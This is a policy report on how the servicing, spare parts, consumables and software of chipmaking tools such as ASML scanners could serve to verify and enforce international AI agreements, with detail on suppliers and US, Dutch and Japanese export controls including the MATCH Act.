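# Chipmaking equipment servicing and spare parts as a lever for verifying AI agreements

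## Why do chip factories still need the toolmaker after a machine is installed?

Servicing keeps the machines in a chip factory running after they are sold. It includes installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training and technical advice. The companies that build the machines, called toolmakers, do much of this work themselves, on site or remotely. Major toolmakers include ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Their customers run fabs, the factories that make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Advanced AI systems run on chips made in fabs, so the fabs' dependence on servicing could matter to an international agreement that limits AI.

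ASML reported sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, a quarter of which (€8.2 billion) came from service and upgrades. The share was closer to 30% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). Servicing brings in this much partly because the machines last so long. ASML's *Strategic report* says that about 95% of the systems the company sold in the past 30 years are still in use. These machines make up its installed base. ASML plans to support one model from the early 1990s, the PAS 5500, until at least 2035. Because suppliers drop the old electronics and experienced engineers retire, ASML has turned to redesigning components, recovering lost documentation and reverse engineering. This work would be much harder for an outside repair firm.

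### How a wafer becomes an AI chip

A new fab costs $10–20 billion, and the machines account for 70–80% of that, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A single machine can cost from about $5 million to nearly $400 million.

The fab builds each chip up in layers. A modern chip can have as many as 100, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres, or billionths of a metre. For every layer the wafer goes through roughly the same cycle:

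1. A deposition machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it.
3. A lithography scanner shines light through a mask that carries the pattern for that layer, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the photoresist.
4. The fab bakes and develops the wafer to fix the pattern, and an etching machine uses reactive gases to cut the pattern into the film.
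5. For some layers, a further machine fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The fab then strips off the remaining photoresist.

Between these steps, other machines measure the wafer and look for defects, which are often smaller than 10 nanometres. KLA, which makes such machines, says each chip goes through more than a thousand process steps. ASML estimates that a wafer can take up to six months to finish.

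Packaging comes last. A diamond saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, and each goes onto a base that carries its signals to the rest of the device (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). For an AI chip, the packaging firm also mounts stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, which would otherwise sit idle waiting for data. The memory goes through its own cycles of deposition, lithography and etching, usually in another company's fab, so an AI chip depends on well-maintained machines in at least two places.

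### What the scanners do

Lithography sets the limit on how small the features of a chip can be. Engineers express the limit with the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD (critical dimension) is the size of the smallest feature the scanner can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k₁ covers everything else engineers can improve in the optics and the process.

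DUV immersion scanners use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture. A scanner's resolution is the wavelength divided by the aperture, multiplied by a process factor called k₁. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced methodology of focus control and monitoring on scanner tool*, tested immersion scanners at an aperture of 1.35, which gives 143 nanometres before the k₁ factor. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a resolution of 38 nanometres, so k₁ must be about 0.27. EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard models have an aperture of 0.33, which gives 41 nanometres before the k₁ factor. At an equal k₁, EUV prints features about three and a half times smaller.

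ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners, and it has shipped none to China. IAPS traces this to 2019, when the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block the sales. A fab without EUV can still print very fine patterns by splitting one layer into several DUV exposures, a technique called multiple patterning. This requires more masks and process steps, and each exposure has to line up with the others. Chinese fabs that make advanced chips therefore use their immersion DUV scanners more for each chip, and are harmed more when a scanner goes out of adjustment.

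### Why the machines drift and wear

ASML's latest immersion scanners can process more than 6,000 wafers a day, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*. While doing so, they must place each layer very accurately. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* lists an accuracy of 0.9 nanometres, the width of a few atoms, for layers from a single machine.

At that scale, ordinary operation disturbs the machine. Light heats the lens and the mask, which shifts the printed pattern, so the scanner's software has to compensate. The wafer table, which holds the wafer, has also needed regular maintenance. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* advertises a diamond table with a new coating that removes this need.

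Other parts wear out. In *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, Patrick Pannese of the software company PDF Solutions gives the example of a robot that moves wafers inside a vacuum chamber. The robot is rated for 11 million cycles. At 86,000 moves a day, it would reach that number in about 127 days, so fabs schedule maintenance every 90 days to be safe.

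EUV scanners wear in a distinctive way because of how they make light. A laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin, 60,000 a second in ASML's current commercial machines, and turns each into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains that some of the tin scatters as debris. A flow of gas carries most of it away from the large mirror that collects the light, and the mirror typically lasts well over a year before engineers swap it for a clean one. Van Kampen noted in *EUV optics lifetime* (2016) that the light bounces off about ten mirrors, so a 1% loss at each cuts the machine's output by about 10%. A fifth of an atomic layer of tin on each mirror would be enough to cause that loss.

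A fab can correct much of a machine's drift itself, every day, with software it already has, but worn parts have to be replaced, and someone has to manufacture the replacements.

### People, spare parts, consumables and software

Fabs depend on outsiders in four ways, and the loss of each would hurt at a different speed.

Factories most visibly need the toolmaker for its skilled staff. ASML's *Customer support* puts its support staff at around 10,000. Their knowledge is narrow and deep. Edison Alameda, an EUV support engineer in Arizona profiled in *Our business strategy*, specialises in the parts that position the wafer and the mask. His local team resolves about 95% of problems, and he turns to ASML's regional support network for the rest. ASML also trains its customers' engineers in troubleshooting and maintenance, so a fab that lost outside help could still do some of this work itself.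 It would have the most trouble with the rare faults that even a local ASML team cannot fix.

The laser in a DUV scanner shows why chip factories keep needing spare parts. It produces light in short pulses inside a gas-filled chamber, and the chamber and optics degrade with every pulse. Engineers replace the chamber at the end of its rated life, and *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018) calls it a "consumable module". Cymer (2017), the ASML subsidiary that makes these lasers, said its earlier immersion models needed service after 30 billion pulses, or every seven to eight months in a busy factory. A redesigned chamber extended the interval to 40 billion pulses, or about ten months at the same pace. ASML keeps stocks of parts close to its customers and meets more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours,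 which gives factories less reason to hold large stocks of their own.

Consumables are materials that production uses up, such as photoresist. The fab applies a fresh coat for every layer it patterns, so production stops soon after the supply does unless the fab has a stockpile. The suppliers are mostly chemical companies, and Li names Fujifilm, Dow and JSR. A government that wanted to use this dependence would have to involve firms other than the toolmakers, possibly in different countries.

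Chip factories also rely on the toolmaker for software. ASML states in its *Strategic report* that its scanners could not print the small features of advanced chips without the control software it develops. The software takes measurements from finished wafers, calculates the error and adjusts the scanner for each exposure. Software is not used up as photoresist is, so a fab that stopped receiving updates would probably notice only when it met a fault that needed a patch or wanted to make a new kind of chip.

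### One maintenance visit

After a lithography machine is installed, ASML's engineers watch data from it on dashboards that help them predict failures, such as a fault in the stage that carries wafers through an EUV scanner. The company's machines contain more than 100,000 sensors and actuators. Alameda, an ASML engineer, starts his day at 7:00 with a report from the night team on the problems of the past 12 hours. By 8:00 he is preparing to meet the customer, to whom he presents his data, a plan and the expected result. He has to justify any request for time on the machine because a stopped scanner can cost a fab thousands of euros per minute, which comes to roughly a million euros at the least over eight hours.

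ASML's first-line engineers then work on the machine inside the fab while Alameda reads the data remotely and directs the repair. If they need a new module, the local team receives it, fits it and recalibrates the machine. Techniekwerkt's *Field Service Engineer*, a job advertisement for this kind of work, lists all of these tasks except fitting, along with testing and the crating and uncrating of modules.

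Before a repaired machine can make chips again, the fab has to requalify it by showing that it works as accurately as before. In many machines, engineers use wafer-shaped wireless sensors to check for tilt, vibration and stray particles. For scanners, Chen and colleagues describe periodic runs of test wafers to look for particles, defects and instability. *Lithographic Apparatus and Device Manufacturing Method* (Padiy and Menchtchikov, 2011), an ASML patent application, describes a method in which the scanner prints a special pattern on a few monitor wafers right after calibration, and these become the baseline. About once a day, the fab then measures monitor wafers, works out how far the scanner has drifted and applies corrections to the next production wafers. This takes only 4 to 12 monitor wafers a week for each scanner.

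During such a visit, the toolmaker's staff work inside the building, can see detailed data about the machine and help decide when it restarts. They also owe the customer discretion. Alameda speaks of "respecting the sensitive nature of their information". A fab would have good reason to object if its repair crew started reporting to a foreign government.

### Why this matters for AI agreements

Several proposals for international agreements on AI would regulate computing hardware, because developers need large amounts of computing power to train the most capable models and run them at scale. Chips are also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Inspectors can count them, and few companies can make the advanced ones, whereas anyone with access to a trained model can copy it as a file. IAPS believes equipment controls have already had a large effect: it expects China to produce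 only 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as US companies do. But limits on chip factories affect only future supply, since existing chips keep working even if the scanners that printed them stop.

Export controls also differ from an agreement in that one group of countries imposes them on another. In an agreement, the parties accept limits on themselves, and each will want to know that the others are complying. Verification is how they check, and enforcement is how they stop or penalize a breach. Under nuclear agreements, separate bodies often do these jobs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examine nuclear sites and report what they find, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all states.

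Servicing might help with both verification and enforcement, which are easy to confuse. If a fab orders twice as many laser chambers as its declared output would require, the order is evidence for verification. If the toolmaker then refuses to deliver the chambers, that is enforcement. But the refusal may also end the visits and orders that produced the evidence, and a fab that expects a refusal has reason to stockpile parts and keep the toolmaker's engineers away from its data.

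Engineers who service a scanner can learn how hard it has been working, but the same machine can print both AI processors and phone chips, and both wear the laser equally. US lawmakers evidently see some merit in the idea that withdrawing servicing could stop a fab, since the MATCH Act, a bill from April 2026, would add licensing requirements for the maintenance of controlled machines. TrendForce expects such restrictions to slow Chinese fabs' expansion and raise their costs, but doubts that restricting one category of equipment would immediately halt existing production lines.

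## Which parts, skills and software can only a few suppliers provide?

Withholding a spare part stops a machine only if the fab cannot get that part elsewhere. Toolmakers buy many of their parts from other companies, so a government that wanted to restrict servicing would need to know who makes each part, and where. ASML, for example, buys about 80% of the materials for its machines from suppliers. About 900 of its 5,100 suppliers provide parts and modules for its products.

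Many parts have only one supplier, especially in EUV scanners, whose parts are so complex and specialised that paying two suppliers often makes no economic sense. ASML says its approach in many cases is "single sourcing, dual competence", which suggests that a second company may know how to make a part even if it has no orders for it.

### DUV immersion scanners

The most advanced Chinese fabs depend on parts for DUV immersion machines, including the excimer laser that produces the light. ASML has two suppliers for this laser: Cymer, a US company it bought in 2013, and Gigaphoton in Japan. According to optics.org's *Gigaphoton to build new excimer laser production facility* (2021), ASML's NXT:2050i immersion scanner uses a Gigaphoton laser, and Gigaphoton planned to double its production capacity by 2023. Gigaphoton claims in its *Company Profile* that it dominates the Asian market. If that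 is roughly right, a US ban on Cymer parts would leave many Asian fabs unaffected unless Japan imposed a ban too.

A fab that already had Cymer lasers would find it harder to switch suppliers. Each company designs its own chambers, so the fab would probably have to replace the whole laser and then requalify the scanner.

Both companies keep making their parts last longer. Cymer's redesigned chamber runs for 40 billion pulses. Gigaphoton extended the life of the chamber in its GT65A laser from 60 billion to 70 billion pulses, and the life of the laser's line-narrowing module, which restricts the light to a very small range of wavelengths, from 60 billion to 110 billion. At Cymer's pace of about 4 billion pulses a month, the GT65A's chamber would last around 17 months and its module more than two years. A later Gigaphoton laser, the GT66A, has an optical module that runs 30% longer between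 maintenance. *Contributing to sustainability delivers maximizing availability by the latest light source* (2023) reports a 20% longer replacement interval for consumable parts in newer models. These improvements save fabs money but weaken the lever, because the same stock of spare parts would keep a fab running longer during a cutoff.

ASML buys its scanners' lenses, mirrors, illuminators (which shape the light before it reaches the mask) and other critical optical parts only from Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company in which it bought a stake of nearly 25% in 2016. Zeiss's capacity limits the number of scanners ASML can build, and ASML says it would in effect go out of business if Zeiss stopped production for long. Scanners already in fabs are probably less exposed. ASML assumes each system will work for 20 years, so a German ban on optics would affect new scanners immediately but existing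 DUV scanners only when a lens degraded or broke.

A wafer stage moves the wafer into position under the lens for each exposure. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that the stage in the newest EUV scanners checks and adjusts the wafer's position 20,000 times a second and is accurate to less than a nanometre. The key supplier is VDL, a Dutch company. Stages in immersion scanners do the same job, using sensors that measure the wafer's position. Immersion scanners also need a hood to keep the film of water in place under the lens while the wafer moves.

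Nikon also makes immersion scanners, so a fab buying a new machine has some choice. Once it owns an ASML scanner, it can't use Nikon replacement parts such as stages or hoods, because they won't fit.

### EUV scanners

TSMC, Samsung and Intel use EUV scanners to make the world's most advanced processors, so an agreement that limited AI chips would have to cover their fabs as well as China's. These companies have almost no choice of supplier for EUV parts.

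Making EUV light takes equipment from at least three companies. TRUMPF, a German firm, supplies the drive laser. Cymer supplies the light source, including the generator that produces the tin droplets, and Zeiss makes the collector mirror. Gigaphoton worked on an EUV source as part of a Japanese consortium, but the consortium gave up because the system was too complex. According to the optics.org article, this left ASML and Cymer as the only provider of reliable EUV sources. Gigaphoton is therefore an alternative to Cymer only for DUV.

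The collector mirror is the Zeiss part with the clearest role in servicing. Engineers have to replace it regularly, so if Germany cut off the supply, existing EUV fabs could begin to be affected within a year or two, unless ASML could clean and recoat enough used mirrors itself.

The other mirrors are even harder to copy. According to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026), if one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its surface would deviate by no more than a tenth of a millimetre. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optical system in the newest EUV scanners has around 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce. Developing it took more than 10 million working hours. ASML's own team in Connecticut supplies the module that handles the mask.

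Fabs also use pellicles, thin membranes that keep particles off the mask. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that ASML's current silicon-based pellicle lets through more than 90% of the light. Carbon nanotube membranes let through up to 97% and can survive temperatures above 1,500°C, which will matter as light sources become more powerful. Because an EUV mask reflects light, the light crosses the pellicle twice, so more than 81% gets through in total with the silicon pellicle and up to 94% with nanotubes. Mitsui Chemicals in Japan is building capacity for 5,000 nanotube pellicles a year and aimed to start selling them in 2026. A fab that ran out of pellicles could still print chips, but with a greater risk that particles on the mask would ruin some of them.

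### Who knows how to repair what

Fitting and adjusting these parts takes skills that no single company has in full. TRUMPF trains ASML's staff to do more than 95% of service actions on the EUV drive laser themselves, according to Martin Sauter, who runs TRUMPF's service for these lasers. He said this in Schilling's *The reliability of our products is key*, an interview that TRUMPF published. TRUMPF's specialists do the rest, and its experts offer help by phone within 30 minutes. The company has more than 500 people in this service network. Its training and spare parts centres are in Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and it runs a warehouse near ASML that delivers every day of the year.

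ASML's local teams similarly pass the hardest problems to a regional network. A difficult laser fault might therefore go from the fab's engineers to ASML's local team, then to ASML's specialists and finally to TRUMPF.

Most repairs would continue if TRUMPF alone withdrew, but probably not for very long. If 5% of service actions need a TRUMPF specialist and faults occur independently, a laser has a slightly better than even chance of needing one within 14 service actions. TRUMPF's figure is also a share of jobs, not of lost production time. The rare faults that need a specialist are presumably the slowest to fix, so they may account for much more than 5% of the downtime.

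Even within ASML, people who worked on the light source often have no idea how the optics work, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia. Gilli and colleagues report that a customer-support engineer trains for close to a year, at centres in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine unsupervised. Some of what they learn is hard to write down. One engineer felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose and realised it was going to fail. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped.

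Dependence on a few suppliers affects how useful a smuggled machine would be. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected an EUV scanner had reached China. ASML denied this, and by late July nobody had published evidence for it. Gilli and colleagues argue that such a machine would be of limited use because it needs constant adjustment, hands-on servicing, and a steady supply of spare parts and software updates. The argument is weaker for DUV scanners, because Chinese fabs have run them for years and ASML has trained many of its customers' engineers.

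ASML is the obvious supplier of the software that runs its scanners. Fabs have more choice in related software, since Applied Materials and KLA sell competing products that help fabs print complex patterns. ASML also warns investors that its customers may do more of their own servicing or hire other companies to do it. This suggests that fabs depend on ASML partly for convenience and cost, and a fab facing a cutoff would have a strong reason to find out how much it could do without ASML.

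### How ASML organises its servicing

ASML's sales of services and upgrades grew by 26% in 2025 to €8.2 billion, while sales of new systems grew by 12%. ASML attributes the growth in services and upgrades to its larger installed base, heavier use of the machines by some customers and more upgrades of EUV scanners already in use. Because the €8.2 billion includes upgrades, it overstates how much fabs spend on keeping their machines running. ASML makes a gross margin of about 51% on services and upgrades, close to the 53% it makes on new systems. It expects services and upgrades to bring in €11–13 billion a year by 2030.

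About 10,000 of ASML's more than 44,000 employees work in customer support. ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* reports that more than 5,000 of its machines were in fabs at the end of 2022, so there are fewer than two support employees per machine. These employees could not easily also take on the work of another large supplier.

ASML repairs worn parts for reuse, and in 2025 it reused 90% of the parts returned from fabs and its own factories. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing* lists repair centres in mainland China, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and three US cities. ASML told the South China Morning Post that the new Beijing centre would replace an older one.

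ASML's local repair centres have handled only a small part of the work, so the one in Beijing probably does little to make Chinese fabs less dependent on the Netherlands. ASML opened the centres because sending parts back to a factory is slow and expensive, and said in 2023 that it aimed to locally repair 10% of the parts needing service by 2025. During a cutoff, a Chinese fab would have no official way to exchange most of its worn parts for repaired ones.

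### Etching and deposition machines

Fabs have more alternatives for the machines that etch patterns and deposit films. Three kinds of parts matter most for servicing:

- **Power generators** supply the radio-frequency energy that turns gas into plasma, the electrically charged gas that does the etching or helps to deposit the film. TRUMPF makes them in Germany, and Advanced Energy and MKS make them in the United States.
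- **Electrostatic chucks** hold the wafer flat with an electric charge and help to control its temperature. Japanese ceramics companies such as NGK and Kyocera make them.
- **Chamber parts** line the space where the process takes place. Plasma eats into them and films build up on them, so fabs have to clean or replace them regularly.

Repair does not always require a service visit. TRUMPF says that only 1% of its generators fail. When one does, the fab installs another and sends the faulty one to a TRUMPF service centre. A fab could prepare for a cutoff simply by stocking more generators. TRUMPF also works with customers to replace other companies' discontinued generators with its own, so it is possible to switch makers.

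Toolmakers sell many chamber parts as kits. *Spares and services*, from the Dutch deposition machine maker ASM, describes sets of refurbished and tested parts that a fab can install together. Kits save time and reduce the risk of fitting the wrong part. They also give the fab less practice in managing and refurbishing individual parts, skills it would need if the kits stopped coming.

Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in other chipmaking steps than in lithography. Nikkei Asia found that each of those steps has a potential Chinese challenger to the foreign market leaders.

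### Photoresist and process gases

Fabs rely mainly on three Japanese companies for EUV photoresist: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical. Lam Research in the United States and Dongjin Semichem in South Korea are developing alternatives.

Changing photoresist suppliers is slow because a photoresist has to meet conflicting requirements. For example, it must react to small amounts of light while producing fine lines with smooth edges. It must also release very few molecules during exposure, since these can contaminate the scanner's optics. Before using a new photoresist in volume, a fab has to test it with the scanner and every related step, including coating, development, etching and inspection.

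Japanese companies similarly dominate the supply of other products that EUV fabs need. According to Gilli and colleagues, Tokyo Electron supplies essentially all the machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist and develop it. Only two or three companies, including Hoya and AGC, make the blank plates for EUV masks. Lasertec has a near-monopoly on machines that inspect the masks with EUV light. Japan could therefore severely disrupt an EUV fab without interfering with the scanner.

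Process gases are a weaker lever because several companies sell them, including Air Liquide in France and Nippon Sanso in Japan. Etching machines use reactive gases, excimer lasers use argon, fluorine and neon, and EUV scanners use a stream of hydrogen to protect their mirrors. New equipment should let fabs recover 80% of the hydrogen from EUV scanners, which would reduce how much they need to buy.

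### No country controls the whole chain

The table starts with the inputs that would be hardest to replace. The order is a judgement, based on how many companies supply each input and how closely it must match a particular machine.

| Input | Main suppliers | Alternatives | Needed by fabs without EUV? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV optics, including the collector | Zeiss (Germany) | None | No |
| EUV light source, including the droplet generator | Cymer (US; owned by ASML) | None | No |
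| EUV drive laser | TRUMPF (Germany) | None in use | No |
| Machines that coat and develop EUV photoresist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Almost none | No |
| Scanner software and diagnosis of rare faults | ASML (Netherlands) | The fab's own engineers or other service firms, for part of the work | Yes |
| DUV optics, stages and immersion parts | ASML (Netherlands), Zeiss (Germany) | Nikon (Japan), but only as a complete scanner | Yes |
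| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu (Japan) | Lam Research (US), Dongjin (South Korea) | No, but they need other types |
| DUV laser parts | Cymer (US), Gigaphoton (Japan) | The other company, probably by replacing the whole laser | Yes |
| Generators, chucks and chamber parts | Companies in the US, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands | Several, some of them Chinese | Yes |
| Process gases | Companies in many countries | Many | Yes |

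The inputs with the fewest suppliers are mostly for EUV machines, which China does not have. Germany could stop ASML from building EUV scanners by withholding Zeiss optics or TRUMPF lasers. The United States could do the same with Cymer's light sources, and the Netherlands could block exports of the finished machines. Any of these countries could act alone, but most of the affected fabs would be in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

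A cutoff aimed at Chinese fabs would need more cooperation. The Dutch government could do the most by itself, because ASML provides the skilled staff, the software and many of the parts for its immersion scanners. But if the United States and Japan did not take part, a Chinese fab could still buy Nikon scanners, parts for its lasers and most of what its etching and deposition machines need. ASML's own factories are also spread across the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

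China also has some leverage, because ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets. In 2025 China restricted exports of some rare earths and their use in products made abroad, then suspended the restrictions for a year as part of a trade agreement with the United States. ASML had been preparing since early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers, but kept its precautions in place.

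## What do export controls say about servicing?

A cutoff aimed at Chinese fabs would need the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to act together, but their laws on servicing differ. Export controls work best on goods. A government lists a product, and anyone who wants to ship it to certain countries needs a licence. This works less well for repairs. The law can treat any spare parts, software and technical documents that engineers bring as exports, but their labour usually isn't controlled unless a government writes a rule about the people doing the work.

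Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on how officials review applications. Under a policy of denial, they refuse every application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. If the law sets neither standard, officials have much more freedom, so one government can refuse nearly every application and the next can routinely approve them under the same legal text.

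### The 2022 US rule on people

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs most American export controls, restricted supplies to advanced Chinese fabs on 7 October 2022. The rule covered fabs that made processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or DRAM (working memory) at 18 nanometres or below.

BIS now required a licence for any product under US export jurisdiction, even an ordinary spare part, if the supplier knew it was going to one of these fabs. "US persons" also needed a licence to support production there, even if everything they supplied was foreign. US persons include American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the United States. Support includes shipping goods, arranging shipments and servicing machines. If the fab's owner was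 Chinese, BIS would refuse the licence by default.

Applied Materials is a US person, so the rule applied even if it sent a Japanese engineer with a Japanese part. ASML, which is not a US person, could still send a Dutch engineer with a Dutch part, but at first it could not send its American employees. In October 2023, BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American at ASML could then service an advanced Chinese fab without a licence under this rule. The exemption did not help Applied Materials, because the company itself still needed a licence.

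The rule therefore restricts American toolmakers much more than their foreign competitors. US companies have complained about this disparity ever since, and it explains much of the later pressure on the Netherlands and Japan.

### The Dutch and Japanese lists

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. On 1 September, the Dutch government began requiring licences for several kinds of equipment, including ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i onwards. In September 2024 it added two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the United States had already tried to control under its own rules.

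The Netherlands and Japan control listed products and some related software and technology. They have no equivalent of the US persons rule, so a Dutch or Japanese engineer does not need a licence simply because the customer makes advanced chips. Whether the engineer needs one depends on whether the parts, software or technical information they supply are on the list.

The Dutch government has some control over servicing because ASML needs Dutch licences for some of the parts and software it supplies for restricted scanners. These licences expire, so the government could reduce servicing without a new law by not renewing them.

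### US pressure over older contracts

Chinese fabs bought many of their immersion scanners, along with maintenance contracts, before the controls began. In 2024 the Biden administration pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing the most important of these machines. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said that March that US officials wanted allies to stop servicing key components, which he distinguished from parts that Chinese companies could repair themselves. The distinction was sensible, since withholding a repair that the fab can do itself costs the toolmaker money and achieves little.

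Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts lapse at the end of the year. The US and Dutch governments reportedly reached a handshake agreement to restrict servicing, but the Dutch backed away after Donald Trump won the US election in November.

An informal agreement of this kind is quick to make and spares both governments a public dispute. But a government can abandon it without repealing anything, and companies cannot plan around terms they have not seen.

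### The foreign direct product rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its controls to much more foreign-made chipmaking equipment through a foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that had already cut Huawei off from many foreign-made chips. Such a rule applies to a product made outside the United States if US technology or software helped to produce it, and can also apply if the factory that made it relies on American equipment. Under the 2024 version, a single chip inside a machine can bring the machine under US jurisdiction. Nearly every modern chipmaking machine contains chips, and most chip factories use some American equipment.

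BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which means they need a licence to receive American goods. For a smaller group of chipmaking sites on the list, the new rule covered an especially wide range of foreign products.

However, BIS exempted shipments from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. It expected these governments to apply their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not exempt. As a result, ASML might need a US licence to send a spare part from its stocks in Taiwan or South Korea, but not from the Netherlands.

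The rule also applies only to products, software and technology, so it does not cover a Dutch engineer's labour. An older provision, General Prohibition 10, does restrict some servicing. It forbids anyone to service an item under US jurisdiction if they know it was exported illegally. ASML's engineers could not lawfully repair a scanner under US jurisdiction that they knew had been smuggled. But the prohibition does not cover machines that Chinese fabs bought legally, which are most of the installed base.

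### What ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do

Under current law, ASML and Tokyo Electron can do much more for an advanced Chinese fab than their American competitors can. The table shows the general rules for machines that a Chinese-owned fab bought legally.

| Part of the repair | American toolmaker | ASML or Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's visit or remote diagnosis | Needs a US licence, which BIS will normally refuse | Generally needs no US licence |
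| Spare part made in the United States | Needs a US licence | Needs a US licence |
| Spare part made in the Netherlands or Japan | Needs a US licence | Needs a licence from the home government if the part is on its list; usually needs no US licence |
| Software and technical information | Needs a US licence | Depends on where it was developed and whether the home government lists it |

The laser is probably ASML's largest practical difficulty. A laser chamber that Cymer makes in the United States remains under US jurisdiction even if ASML ships it from a Dutch warehouse. Cymer is itself a US person, although it belongs to a Dutch company. A Gigaphoton chamber made in Japan avoids most of these problems, but it fits only Gigaphoton's lasers. Two immersion scanners in the same fab could therefore face different restrictions if ASML built them with lasers from different suppliers.

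None of these rules restricts routine servicing in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, where fabs make most of the world's advanced AI chips. An agreement that also covered those fabs would need new law.

### Annual permission for Korean-owned fabs in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. Both fabs crossed the thresholds in the 2022 rule, so the United States had to decide whether to let its toolmakers keep supplying two companies from an allied country. It first exempted the companies for one year. In October 2023, it made the permission open-ended by naming them "validated end-users".

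A validated end-user can receive approved American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it must keep records and accept on-site reviews by US officials. The United States therefore already has a legal model in which a fab in China gives up some privacy for reliable supplies.

BIS announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw this status from the Korean companies' Chinese fabs on 31 December. It said it intended to grant licences for what the fabs needed to keep running, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. It expected to receive about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result. At the end of December the United States granted both companies annual licences for 2026.

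Under the annual licences, supplies stop unless US officials renew the licence, whereas under the open-ended system they continued until officials acted to stop them. This change would make servicing much easier to use for enforcement, because a government could let a licence expire without proving a breach or winning a vote. However, the fab bears the risk that a licence will lapse because of an unrelated trade dispute or a slow bureaucracy.

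Maintenance can be hard to tell from an upgrade. Toolmakers continually improve their parts, so a replacement may make a machine faster or more accurate than before. Officials would need engineers who could tell whether a fab had ordered a part to restore its old output or to increase it.

Some parts also last longer than an annual licence. A Gigaphoton laser chamber, for example, can last around 17 months. If engineers fitted a new one just before the licence ran out, the fab would not need another for more than a year. A licensing authority could reduce this problem by limiting how many parts the fab may hold, but it would then have to check the storeroom.

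Samsung and SK Hynix are an easy case for annual licensing because their home government is a US ally and both companies also need American equipment for their fabs in South Korea. A Chinese company would have more reason to replace its suppliers than to accept such terms.

### The MATCH Act's definition of servicing

The MATCH Act would explicitly include servicing in the export controls. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with ten co-sponsors. In June he offered a revised version, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

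Both texts define servicing to include the usual work of a toolmaker's engineers, in person or remote, as well as refurbishment and testing. The definition includes training, so a toolmaker could not avoid the law by teaching the fab's engineers to do the repairs. It also includes "process adjustments" and application support, which help a fab make better chips on a machine that already works. It excludes spare parts because the bill controls them separately, as exports.

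If allies do not adopt matching controls, the bill would require a licence for "all servicing" of relevant items in a covered fab. The literal wording covers work by the fab's own technicians. The United States has no practical way to stop a Chinese employee from recalibrating a Chinese-owned scanner, so the provision would mainly affect foreign companies with business or assets to lose in the United States.

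The range of relevant items is also very broad. It includes anything the United States could bring under its export rules, such as foreign products with any controlled American content, or chips presumed to come from American technology. This could extend to consumables, which are not equipment. For example, a Japanese photoresist would count if American technology played the necessary part in making it.

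### Which fabs the bill covers

The April bill would cover any fab in China that makes advanced chips, except those that already existed when it became law and that a foreign company still owned and operated. Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese fabs fit this exemption, so their annual licences could continue.

The bill also covers any facility that a listed company has ever owned, whatever the facility makes. The list includes Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, and three companies that an earlier defence law restricts: SMIC, which makes processors, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It also includes Chinese toolmakers, presumably to stop them from learning from foreign machines in their own laboratories. The bill extends to many of these companies' affiliates and joint-venture partners. Many fabs that make only older kinds of chip would therefore lose servicing.

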